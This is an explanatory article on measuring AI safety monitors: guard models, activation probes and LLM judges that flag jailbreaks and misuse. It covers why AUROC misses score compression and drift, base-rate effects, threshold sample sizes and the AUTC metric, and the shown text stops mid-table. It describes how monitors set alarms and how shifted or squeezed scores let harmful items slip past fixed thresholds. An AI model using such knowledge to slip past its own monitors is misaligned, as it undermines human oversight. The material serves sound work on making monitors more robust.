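# Why score margin, not only ranking accuracy, matters for AI safety monitors

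## How a monitor's scores become alarms, and what ranking accuracy leaves out

An AI safety monitor scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal states for signs of harm. Companies run monitors alongside their large language models because safety training does not stop all misuse. Some users find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get the model to give answers it would otherwise refuse. The monitor gives each item a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold. An alarm may halt the reply, send the conversation to a slower, more careful check, or bring in a human reviewer.

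Researchers usually judge a monitor by its ranking accuracy, which is how often a harmful item scores above a harmless one. Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are or where the threshold falls among them, and a company that runs the monitor depends on both.

### Where the score comes from

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, fed conversations turn by turn to Llama Guard, a well-known guard model, and used the probability it gave to the word "safe" as their signal. A low probability is suspicious, so their alarm sounds when the signal falls below the threshold. Subtracting the signal from 1 gives the usual direction, where higher scores are more suspicious.

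An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the only extra computation is running the probe itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe another probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters and produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The alarm goes off at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

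A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as the monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, uses one prompt that requests only a yes-or-no judgement and another that adds a category, a severity rating and quoted evidence. The developer has no threshold to adjust if the model gives only a yes-or-no judgement, but does if the prompt requests a suspicion score. The scale may still be coarse. Whole numbers from 0 to 10 allow only eleven different scores, so many items will tie.

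### Six scores and a threshold

Suppose a monitor scores three benign items (A, B and C) and three harmful ones (D, E and F). The table lists the original scores, the same scores squeezed into a narrow band, and the squeezed scores after a small upward shift.

| Item | True kind | Original score | Squeezed score | Squeezed score plus 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | 0.10 | 0.484 | 0.494 |
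| B | benign | 0.30 | 0.492 | 0.502 |
| C | benign | 0.60 | 0.504 | 0.514 |
| D | harmful | 0.40 | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| E | harmful | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.522 |
| F | harmful | 0.90 | 0.516 | 0.526 |

With the original scores and a threshold of 0.50, the monitor flags E and F, which are harmful (true positives), and C, which is benign (a false positive). It correctly passes A and B (true negatives) and misses D (a false negative). The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of benign items that the monitor flags, here 1 in 3. The true-positive rate, or TPR, is the share of harmful items that it flags, here 2 in 3. The monitor's operating point is the pair of these rates at the threshold in use.

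Moving the threshold changes the operating point. At 0.70 the false alarm on C disappears and the monitor still catches E and F. At 0.35 it catches all three harmful items but flags C again. Some apparent improvements to a monitor do little more than shift the operating point in this way. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, monitors given worked examples in their prompts often missed less misbehaviour but raised substantially more false alarms.

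The standard measure of ranking accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) showed that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a monitor, the AUROC is an average over all pairs of one harmful and one benign item. A pair counts 1 if the harmful item scores higher, ½ if the two tie, and 0 if the benign item scores higher.

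Pairing each of the three benign items with each of the other three gives nine pairs. D (0.40) scores above A and B but below C, which gives 2 points. E and F each score above all three benign items, which gives 3 points each. The total is 8 out of 9, an AUROC of about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Hanley and McNeil did the same calculation for a reader who had rated 109 CT scans on a five-step scale. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans made 2,958 pairs, and the AUROC was 0.893.

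Multiplying each of the six scores by 0.04 and adding 0.48 puts them all between 0.48 and 0.52 without changing their order. All nine comparisons come out the same way, and the AUROC is still 8 out of 9, because, as Hanley and McNeil point out, the statistic depends only on the rankings, not the values. Applying the same change to the threshold moves it from 0.70 to 0.508, and the monitor still flags only E and F.

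Only the distances have changed. In the original scores, C and E were 0.20 apart, with the threshold halfway between them. In the squeezed scores, they are 0.008 apart, and the threshold is 0.004 from each.

Suppose every score rises by 0.01. With the original scores, C moves to 0.61, still below the threshold of 0.70, so the alarms don't change. With the squeezed scores, C moves to 0.514, above the threshold, and the false-positive rate rises from zero to one in three. If every score falls by 0.01 instead, E and F drop to 0.502 and 0.506, and the monitor with squeezed scores catches nothing. The AUROC is 8 out of 9 in every case. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) explains that AUROC "reads no threshold", so shifting all the scores equally leaves it unchanged, even though benign prompts may cross the threshold.

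### Margin, compression, saturation and drift

The score margin is the distance that shrank in the example. The term covers both the distance between the scores of harmful and benign items and the distance between either group and the threshold, and researchers measure it in several ways. Compression occurs when benign and harmful scores crowd into a narrow band but keep their order, as in the squeezed column.

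Saturation is a related condition in which so many scores are close to 0 or 1 that items tie or nearly tie. It arises easily because many monitors, including the Iris Cyber Probe, compute an unbounded raw score and then convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Raw scores of 0 and 2 become 0.50 and 0.88, but raw scores of 10 and 12, which are equally far apart, become 0.99995 and 0.99999. Software that stores three decimal places would record the last two as 1.000, turning a ranked pair into a tie, which counts as half a point in the AUROC. Saturation can therefore lower the AUROC a little once scores are rounded, whereas compression that preserves the order cannot.

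Drift is a change in the scores after someone has set the threshold. New inputs can cause it. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones. A new version of the monitor or the underlying model can also cause drift. Shire and Kim study the case where a developer replaces the language model whose internal states a probe reads, but keeps the same probe and threshold.

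### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Nearly all the material that a monitor checks in public use is harmless. Suppose that 1 item in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million items, even if the monitor catches all 100 harmful ones, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to about half. Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

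A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some things a company might want to detect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025, as Gizmodo reported, that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT receives about 18 billion messages a week, so a monitor for these signs with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 180 million ordinary messages weekly and at most 1.8 million that show possible signs.

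When harm is more common, a monitor can have a much higher false-positive rate and still raise mostly real alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misconduct in advance, uses a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that catches exactly three quarters of the bad cases can reach 70% real alarms with a false-positive rate as high as 2.8%. None of the models in the benchmark met both of these lenient conditions.

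Companies choose their thresholds accordingly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set classifier thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial. An earlier system had refused 0.38%, which they give as one reason it was hard to deploy. A higher rate is tolerable where an alarm only triggers a second check. In the final system, a probe screens traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

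All this confines a deployed monitor to the far left of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate is small, while the AUROC averages over the whole curve. A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform badly in the region where it is used. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in its working material. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent misbehaved. Gao had wanted at least 40 such tasks and treats the test as underpowered.

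Part of that gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while each task had ten. If the attempts were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would produce at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks, so a false-alarm budget set per task requires a much stricter threshold.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the problem lay in the scores themselves. The paper tested a detector that compares a model's internal states with those for stored benign and malicious prompts. The detector had an AUROC of 0.942 against one family of jailbreaks, which add a specially built string of text to the request. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, but all of them at a slightly lower threshold that flagged 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks had scores in a narrow range just below the first threshold.

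These two results show that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a given operating point, but they do not alone justify measuring margin in score units. Squeezing or stretching all the scores and moving the threshold with them would leave those detection rates unchanged. A deployer could find both failures by checking the TPR at a low FPR. The squeezed monitor in the six-score example has a different weakness, which appears only when scores change and the threshold stays fixed.

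### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on monitors use "calibration" in two unrelated senses. Probability calibration is how closely a monitor's scores, read as probabilities, match how often items are actually harmful. For example, about 80% of the items that score 0.8 should be harmful. The other sense is setting a threshold to meet a target false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues use the word this way when they score a set of benign prompts and, for a 5% target, set the threshold at the value that 95% of those scores do not exceed. Shire and Kim also use it this way and warn readers that they do not mean probability calibration.

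A monitor can be well calibrated but bad at raising alarms, or good at raising alarms but poorly calibrated. If a developer halves a monitor's calibrated scores, they are no longer accurate probabilities, but the alarms stay the same if the threshold is halved too. If 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that gives every item a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but useless for raising alarms.

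A threshold set for a low false-positive rate also depends on few data points. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest benign score, so a handful of unusual prompts determines it. Gao calculates that a deployer needs at least 59 independent benign cases before any finite threshold can guarantee, at 95% confidence, a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% limit. The guarantee holds only while new benign cases come from the same population as the old ones, and drift breaks that assumption.

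### The claim and the main objection

The argument for measuring score margin as well as AUROC is that a monitor can rank almost perfectly while its scores lie so close together that a small drift makes the threshold useless. The main objection is that a margin in raw score units is meaningless until it is compared with the size of the drift. The squeezed monitor failed only because the shift stayed at 0.01 while every distance between scores shrank 25-fold, and whatever compresses a real monitor's scores may compress their drift just as much. On this view, developers should measure the relative margin, which is the score margin divided by the size of the drift or noise in the scores.

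## When a narrow score band makes a threshold fragile

When scores drift past a fixed threshold, the damage depends on how many items score close to it. Compressing the scores into a narrower band puts more items near the threshold. Whether that does harm depends on whether the drift occurs before or after the compression.

### What rescaling leaves alone

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the linear squeezing in the six-score example leaves it unchanged, as does any other strictly increasing function g. Such a function always gives a larger output for a larger input, so it keeps the order and leaves tied pairs tied. Examples include multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant and applying the logistic function.

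The error rates also stay the same, provided the threshold moves with the scores. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this for the tools that US courts use to predict violent offences by defendants awaiting trial. An item scores at least t exactly when its transformed score is at least g(t), so the same items raise the alarm and the TPR and FPR do not change. Pollanen concludes that rescaling cannot improve a weak tool, but the proof also implies that rescaling does not make a good tool less accurate. The whole ROC curve is unchanged, so the TPR at a low FPR cannot be used to detect compression either.

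The proof requires g to be strictly increasing. Rounding is not strictly increasing because it merges different scores into one, and Pollanen notes that the guarantee fails at thresholds within a range of scores merged this way.

### The density rule

Suppose every score rises by a small amount δ while the threshold stays at t. Benign items whose old scores lay between t − δ and t become false positives. If F0(x) is the share of benign items scoring below x, the false-positive rate rises from 1 − F0(t) to 1 − F0(t − δ). This increase is about f0(t)·δ, where f0, the slope of F0, is the density of benign scores, or the share of benign items per unit of score. Similarly, if every score falls by δ, the detection rate drops by about f1(t)·δ, where f1 is the density of harmful scores.

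If the monitor reports a + cS instead of S, with c between 0 and 1, benign items that filled a score interval of width w fill one of width cw. The benign density at the matching threshold therefore rises from f0(t) to f0(t)/c. With c = 0.1, the same shift in the reported score pushes about ten times as many benign items over the threshold.

In a hypothetical example, monitor A gives benign items a mean score of 0.20 and harmful items a mean score of 0.40, with both groups normally distributed and a standard deviation of 0.05 in each. Monitor B's score is 0.45 plus one-tenth of A's, so its means are 0.47 and 0.49 and its standard deviations are 0.005. Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.998. A 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, which is 0.316 for A and 0.4816 for B. At those thresholds, each monitor catches 95.3% of harmful items. The table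 gives their operating points when the reported scores shift but the thresholds stay fixed.

| Shift in reported score | A: false positives | A: detections | B: false positives | B: detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 95.3% | 1.0% | 95.3% |
| +0.001 | 1.05% | 95.5% | 1.67% | 97.0% |
| +0.02 | 2.7% | 98.1% | 95.3% | nearly 100% |
| −0.02 | 0.3% | 89.9% | nearly 0% | 1.0% |

The benign density at the threshold is 0.53 for A and 5.3 for B. For the shift of 0.001, the rule predicts that the false positive rate rises by 0.05 percentage points for A and 0.53 for B; the true rises are 0.05 and 0.67. For the shift of 0.02, it predicts false positive rates of 2.1% for A, which is a little low, and 11.7% for B, which is far too low. The predictions are low because the rule assumes a constant density across the strip, while the density climbs steeply towards the benign mean. For B, 0.02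 is the distance between the two means, so the shift moves the benign scores to where the harmful scores were.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) also shows that AUROC can miss a shift in scores, using a much weaker monitor built on 1,200 artificial data points. Adding a large constant to every score left the AUROC unchanged at 0.8037, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. A smaller constant lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Varshney constructed these shifts, so the experiment doesn't show how often real monitors shift this way.

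Real drift also need not move every item equally. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* bounds the damage from drift of any shape.

The 2025 paper is about conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a threshold from the ranks of held-out scores. When the score distribution shifts, the share of items above the threshold changes by at most √(2LW). Here L is the highest density of the original scores, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

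The square root comes from the worst case, in which drift moves only the items just below the threshold. If the density there is L, lifting everything within a distance w over the threshold moves a share Lw of the items, and the average movement across all items is Lw²/2. Setting that average equal to W gives a share of √(2LW). For monitor A and a shift of 0.02, the bound allows a change of 56 percentage points, but the actual change is 1.7, so the bound is far too loose for planning. A uniform shift has to reach 0.0136 to double A's false positive rate from 1% to 2%, while drift that lifts only the nearest 1% of benign items over the threshold does the same with an average movement of about 0.00007, some 180 times less.

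### The relative-margin objection

The table is unfair to monitor B because it shifts both monitors' scores by 0.02. That is 0.4 standard deviations of A's scores but four of B's, and nothing so far justifies giving B a drift ten times as large relative to its spread. Suppose both monitors compute the same internal quantity, which A reports directly and B compresses by a factor of ten. If a new style of prompt raises that quantity by 0.02, A's scores rise by 0.02 and B's by 0.002, and both false-positive rates go to 2.7%. If the quantity falls by 0.02 instead, both monitors catch 89.9%.

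If benign scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the threshold starts z standard deviations above their mean, then an upward shift of δ in those scores makes the false-positive rate equal to the share of a standard normal distribution above z − δ/σ. Squeezing the scores does not change the ratio δ/σ, because it divides δ and σ by the same number.

The result holds without assuming normal curves or linear squeezing. If drift d is added to the score s before any strictly increasing function g is applied, the monitor raises an alarm when g(s + d) ≥ g(t), which happens exactly when s + d ≥ t. The two monitors therefore agree on every item, however narrow B's band is. Squeezing by c also leaves the loose √(2LW) bound unchanged, because it divides L by c and multiplies W by c.

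A margin in raw score units is easy to inflate. A developer can multiply every score by ten and report ten times the margin without making the monitor more robust. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) study detectors that flag images unlike a model's training data. They simulate two detectors with a perfect AUROC, one with a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images and one with almost no gap. They argue that most people would rather deploy the first, because small errors in choosing a threshold ruin the second's performance. But they list as a limitation that transforming the scores changes their own measure of separation, and they leave open whether better separation makes detection more robust in practice.

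The objection is mathematically correct, so there is no case for ranking monitors by raw margin alone. It doesn't settle where drift enters in a real monitor, which is an empirical question. The margin should also be divided by the drift of items near the threshold, not by the average drift. The average would have missed the targeted drift described above, where almost no item moved but the false positives doubled.

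### Where compression does harm

Squeezing B's scores into a narrow band doesn't shrink drift or noise that enters afterward. If a developer averages B's score with a second detector's score, and the second detector drifts by 0.04, the average moves by 0.02. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the reported scores raises A's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5% and lowers its detection rate to 94%. The same noise raises B's false-positive rate to 29% and lowers its detection rate to 66%.

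Unlike a uniform shift, noise also damages the ranking. In this example, B's AUROC drops to 0.75 while A's is 0.996, so a test that includes the noise would reveal the problem. Varshney found a similar pattern after shrinking the part of the artificial data that separates the two classes and leaving the other variation at full size. Reducing that part to 0.3 of its original strength cut the AUROC from 0.804 to 0.670.

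The remedy differs as well. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large constant shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to the weaker signal. To tell the two problems apart, Varshney recommends plotting each item's new score against its old one and fitting a line. A constant shift leaves a slope of 1 and no scatter. Shrinking the signal to 0.6 of its strength gave a slope of 0.69 with some scatter. Pure compression, as in monitor B, would give a low slope with no scatter, and moving the threshold would recover all the lost accuracy.

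Suppose the software rounds scores to two decimal places. This barely affects monitor A, where flagging every stored score of 0.32 or more gives 1.1% false positives and 95.5% detections. Monitor B's stored scores, however, take only a handful of distinct values. Flagging 0.48 and above gives 15.9% false positives, while flagging 0.49 and above gives 0.13% false positives and 84% detections, so no threshold gives a false positive rate near 1%. B's AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.986.

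Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, encountered saturation while testing a method for security detectors on real credit-card fraud records. The scores from boosted trees, a common kind of classifier, saturated at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which hid any lower rates, so Berlin used logistic regression instead. Ties at the highest possible score are especially awkward. If 24 of 59,706 benign items share that score, no threshold can give a false-positive rate between zero and 0.04%.

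B's scores are compressed evenly across the scale, whereas the logistic function mainly compresses scores near the ends. In Berlin's fraud detector, the thresholds for false-positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% were 0.0008, 0.0036 and 0.0207, respectively. Adding 0.0028 to every reported probability would therefore raise the false-positive rate at the 1% threshold to 10%. On the raw scale, before the logistic function is applied, those two thresholds are 1.5 units apart, and the raw score would have to drift that far to have the same effect. The detector is therefore fragile to changes in the reported probability but fairly robust to drift in the raw score.

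A deployer who copies A's threshold of 0.316 to B flags practically everything, because nearly all of B's scores lie above 0.45. Applying B's threshold to A catches only 5% of harmful items. Updating a monitor can cause a subtler form of the same error. Suppose a retrained B reports 0.44 + 0.1A instead of 0.45 + 0.1A. At the old threshold, its detection rate falls from 95% to 37%. Lowering A's scores by 0.01 would have left its detection rate at 93%. Berlin observes that retraining tends to change a detector's scores and so breaks other software that relies on them. This can happen without any shared drift if the two versions use slightly different scales. The relative-margin objection gives no reason to expect such differences to shrink along with the band.

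### Changes of spread, and the tail

Scores can also spread out while their mean stays the same. If the standard deviation of A's benign scores grows by 20%, from 0.05 to 0.06, the false-positive rate at the 1% threshold rises to 2.6%, almost the same as after the shift of 0.02. The AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.995. A 20% widening affects B exactly as much as A, because it is measured relative to each monitor's own standard deviation.

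When scores widen, an item two standard deviations from the mean moves twice as far as an item one standard deviation out, so widening disrupts stricter thresholds more. The table compares widening with a uniform shift for monitor A at four targets.

| Target false-positive rate | After a shift of +0.02 | After a 20% wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.7% (2.1 times the target) | 8.5% (1.7 times) |
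| 1% | 2.7% (2.7 times) | 2.6% (2.6 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.36% (3.6 times) | 0.50% (5.0 times) |
| 0.01% | 0.045% (4.5 times) | 0.097% (9.7 times) |

In both columns, a fixed shift multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target is stricter. For A, lowering the threshold by 0.018 doubles the rate at a 5% target, but a shift of 0.014 is enough at 1% and 0.009 at 0.01%. Because safety monitors need very low rates, the few highest-scoring benign items largely determine how the monitors behave, and the mean and standard deviation of the other benign items can be a poor guide to those few.

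Real scores also tend to have heavier tails than normal curves. When Shire and Kim measured benign scores after model updates, the 99th percentile was further out than it would be in a normal distribution in 8 of 9 cases. A heavier tail thins out more slowly, so a given shift changes the false-positive rate by a smaller proportion. But it also requires a higher threshold, which means fewer detections. Shire and Kim also found that shift and spread together explain the effects of real updates much better than shift alone.

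*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector of adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The paper set thresholds to flag 1%, 5% and 50% of clean images, then added random noise to harmless images and kept only those that the classifier still labelled as before. Mild noise had little effect. Under the strongest noise, the 1% threshold flagged 12.4% of harmless images, the 5% threshold 17.5% and the 50% threshold 57.9%. Each rate rose by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points, but this was a twelvefold increase at the 1% threshold and an increase of only about a sixth at the 50% threshold.

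A uniform shift cannot explain those numbers. If the scores were normally distributed, a shift large enough to raise 1% to 12.4% would also raise 5% to about 32%. The pattern fits better if the scores of roughly one harmless image in nine jumped past nearly every threshold while the other scores barely changed. A wide gap between typical benign and typical harmful scores would not have helped much against such a jump.

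### How many benign items a threshold needs

Even with no drift, a threshold carries sampling error, because the deployer sets it on a finite set of benign items. Berlin derives a planning rule. Suppose the true false-positive rate at a threshold is p. Among n independent benign items, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is close to √(p/n) when p is small. About 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations. To keep that error within a fraction r of the target, set 2√(p/n) = rp and solve for n:

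n ≈ 4/(r²p)

To get a false-positive rate within 25% of a 0.1% target (0.075% to 0.125%), the deployer needs 4/(0.0625 × 0.001) = 64,000 benign items. At the same precision, a 1% target takes 6,400 and a 0.01% target takes 640,000. Whatever the target, 25% precision requires about 64 false alarms, meaning benign items that score above the threshold, and 10% precision requires about 400.

Compressing the scores does not change the sampling error of a threshold chosen by rank. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the exact result. If the scores are independent and continuous, and the threshold is the k-th lowest of n, the share of new items at or below it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. Monitors A and B therefore have identical sampling error. B's threshold varies a tenth as much as A's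 in score units, but B's scores are ten times as dense, so the share of items below the threshold varies equally for both.

The exact distribution also shows how far the true rate can be from the target when the sample is small. With 30 benign items and a 10% target, Ramos and colleagues calculate a probability of about 0.15 that the true rate exceeds 15%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 items as a rough guideline, which typically keeps the true rate between 8% and 12% for a 10% target. That sample size is not enough for strict monitors. With 1,000 items and a 0.1% target, the threshold is the highest benign score in the sample, and the true rate exceeds 0.3% about one time in twenty.

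More sophisticated statistics help very little here. Berlin corrects a small bias from picking a threshold by rank, but with 50,000 benign items and a 0.1% target, the correction is only about 0.6%, while the sampling error is 28% in either direction. In the fraud test, a threshold meant to flag 0.01% of benign transactions flagged 13 out of 139,315 new ones, or 0.0093%. That is closer to the target than a deployer can count on, because only about six of the benign transactions used to set the threshold were expected to score above it.

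The sample sizes also assume independent items, so a set of 64,000 prompts that contains many near-copies provides less information than its size suggests. A small drift in scores can also cancel the precision gained from a large sample. In monitor A, a shift of 0.0033, about 7% of a standard deviation, raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.125%, the upper end of the range that 64,000 items were meant to secure. In monitor B, a shift of 0.00033 in the reported score has the same effect.

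## Ways to measure margin, and what each one rewards

A developer who wants to report score margin alongside AUROC has to choose how to measure it. The most direct proposal comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike a model's training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues designed the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) to penalise detectors whose scores for familiar and unfamiliar images lie close together.

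### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

AUTC is based on the error rates at each threshold, which an ROC curve does not show. One curve plots the false-positive rate against thresholds from 0 to 1, and another plots the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of harmful items that the monitor misses. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better. A detector that gives every benign item 0 and every harmful item 1 has an AUTC of 0. Scores that carry no information give 0.5, and perfectly reversed scores give 1.

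Both areas are simple averages. A benign item that scores 0.3 is a false positive at every threshold up to 0.3 and at none above it, so it contributes 0.3 to the area under the FPR curve. Averaged over all benign items, that area is their mean score, m0. A harmful item that scores 0.8 escapes the monitor at every threshold above 0.8, so it contributes 0.2, and the area under the FNR curve is 1 minus the mean harmful score, m1. Therefore

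AUTC = (m0 + 1 − m1)/2 = (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ = m1 − m0.

AUTC thus contains the same information as Δ, the mean harmful score minus the mean benign score. In the six-score example, the original benign and harmful scores average 0.333 and 0.700, so Δ is 0.367 and AUTC is 0.317. Squeezing the scores reduces Δ to 0.015 and raises AUTC to 0.493, close to the value for a useless monitor, but leaves the AUROC at 0.89.

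Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested AUTC on nine simulated detectors in three groups of three. Within each group, the detectors had the same AUROC to four decimal places, at 100% in the first group, just over 95% in the middle group and almost 85% in the last. Detectors 4 and 6 were both in the middle group. Detector 4 had the worst AUTC of all nine because its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images were barely separated, while Detectors 1 and 6 had the best. AUTC therefore placed Detector 6, which makes ranking errors, ahead of two detectors that make none.

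The measure has had some later use. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, describes it as a measure of score separability that needs no specific threshold.

### The same number under older names

Medical statisticians have used Δ for decades under the name "discrimination slope". *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* defines it as the mean predicted risk among people with a disease minus the mean among people without it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) cite a 1982 article by Yates for it in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

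The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) is a new model's slope minus an old model's slope (Cook, 2018, *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*). *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes the IDI as the overall gain in sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 minus the FPR) over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. AUTC uses the same area calculation, so the IDI is twice the amount by which the new model lowers AUTC.

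When benign and harmful items count equally, AUTC equals the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between an item's score and its true label of 0 or 1. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) matches each way of choosing a threshold to a performance measure, and mean absolute error is the match when the threshold is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An AUTC of 0.317 therefore means that FPR and FNR average 31.7% when the threshold is drawn this way.

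AUTC measures how much a deployer loses by choosing a threshold at random, which no deployer does. Monitor B, from the earlier example, has nearly all its scores between 0.45 and 0.51, so about 94% of the possible thresholds flag practically everything or practically nothing. B's AUTC of 0.49 mostly reflects those thresholds, even though anyone who looked at the scores would rule them out. AUTC therefore doesn't measure how much a deployer loses when scores drift away from a well-chosen threshold.

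### AUTC on two real detectors

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared two published detectors, both trained on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. ODIN slightly perturbs each image, runs it through an ordinary network, and bases its score on the highest class probability. SNGP uses a network that preserves distances between images. Its output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that grows less certain far from its training data.

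The table gives each detector's results on three sets of unfamiliar images. The last column is the share of those images that the detector missed at a threshold that flagged 5% of CIFAR10 images.

| Unfamiliar images | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% |
| tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN | ODIN | 97.9% | 35.2% | 11.4% |
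| LSUN | SNGP | 99.1% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.9% | 40.1% | 50.9% |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

(The paper prints 40.4% for ODIN's AUTC on SVHN, but the two areas it reports average 40.1%.)

On LSUN and SVHN, SNGP has the better AUTC, the better AUROC and the lower miss rate, so using AUTC instead of AUROC doesn't change the choice of detector. The two measures disagree only on tiny ImageNet, where SNGP has the better AUTC but misses more than three times as many images as ODIN. At this operating point, choosing by AUROC would have picked the detector with the lower miss rate on all three datasets, while choosing by AUTC would have done so on two.

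The paper cites another pattern as support for AUTC. When it replaced the 5% threshold with one tuned on CIFAR100, a fourth set of images, the miss rates changed most where AUTC was worst. ODIN's rate on SVHN fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, and SNGP's on tiny ImageNet fell from 14.1% to 3.2%. But each detector also had its lowest AUROC on that same set. A detector that misses many images can improve more when the threshold is lowered, so the comparison can't show that separation caused the larger changes.

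SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN on tiny ImageNet because of where its scores lie on the scale. Its mean scores, calculated from the reported areas, are 0.03 for familiar images and 0.50 for unfamiliar ones, while ODIN's are 0.45 and 0.78. ODIN's high scores for familiar images make its AUTC much worse, although they are harmless with a reasonable threshold of around 0.55.

Rescaling can even reverse which detector has the better AUTC. At the threshold where FPR equals FNR on tiny ImageNet, both rates are 4.7% for ODIN and 8.4% for SNGP. Suppose an increasing function moves each detector's scores almost to 0 if they are below that threshold and almost to 1 if they are above it. The AUTCs become about 4.7% and 8.4%, which puts ODIN ahead, although neither detector's ranking of the images has changed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting AUTC with the error rates at a threshold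 chosen without the test images, and reporting the two areas separately when false positives and misses are not equally serious.

### Why a larger margin can be a worse score

The function that improved ODIN's AUTC works by making every score extreme. This conflicts with probability calibration whenever some items are ambiguous. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts, and it includes a group of prompts that the monitor can't distinguish from one another, 30% of which are harmful. The calibrated score for this group is 0.3, which gives an average absolute error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Scoring them all 0 lowers the error to 0.30, so AUTC improves even though the scores are now overconfident.

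The Brier score, which averages the squared distance between score and label, instead favors the score of 0.3 in the same example. Lower is better, and it is 0.21 for a score of 0.3 and 0.30 for a score of 0.

The following table applies both measures to three hypothetical monitors that each use only two scores. Half the items get the low score, and 10% of those are harmful. The other half get the high score, and 90% of those are harmful. All three monitors sort the items the same way and differ only in the numbers they use as scores.

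| Scores reported | AUROC | AUTC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 (compressed) | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
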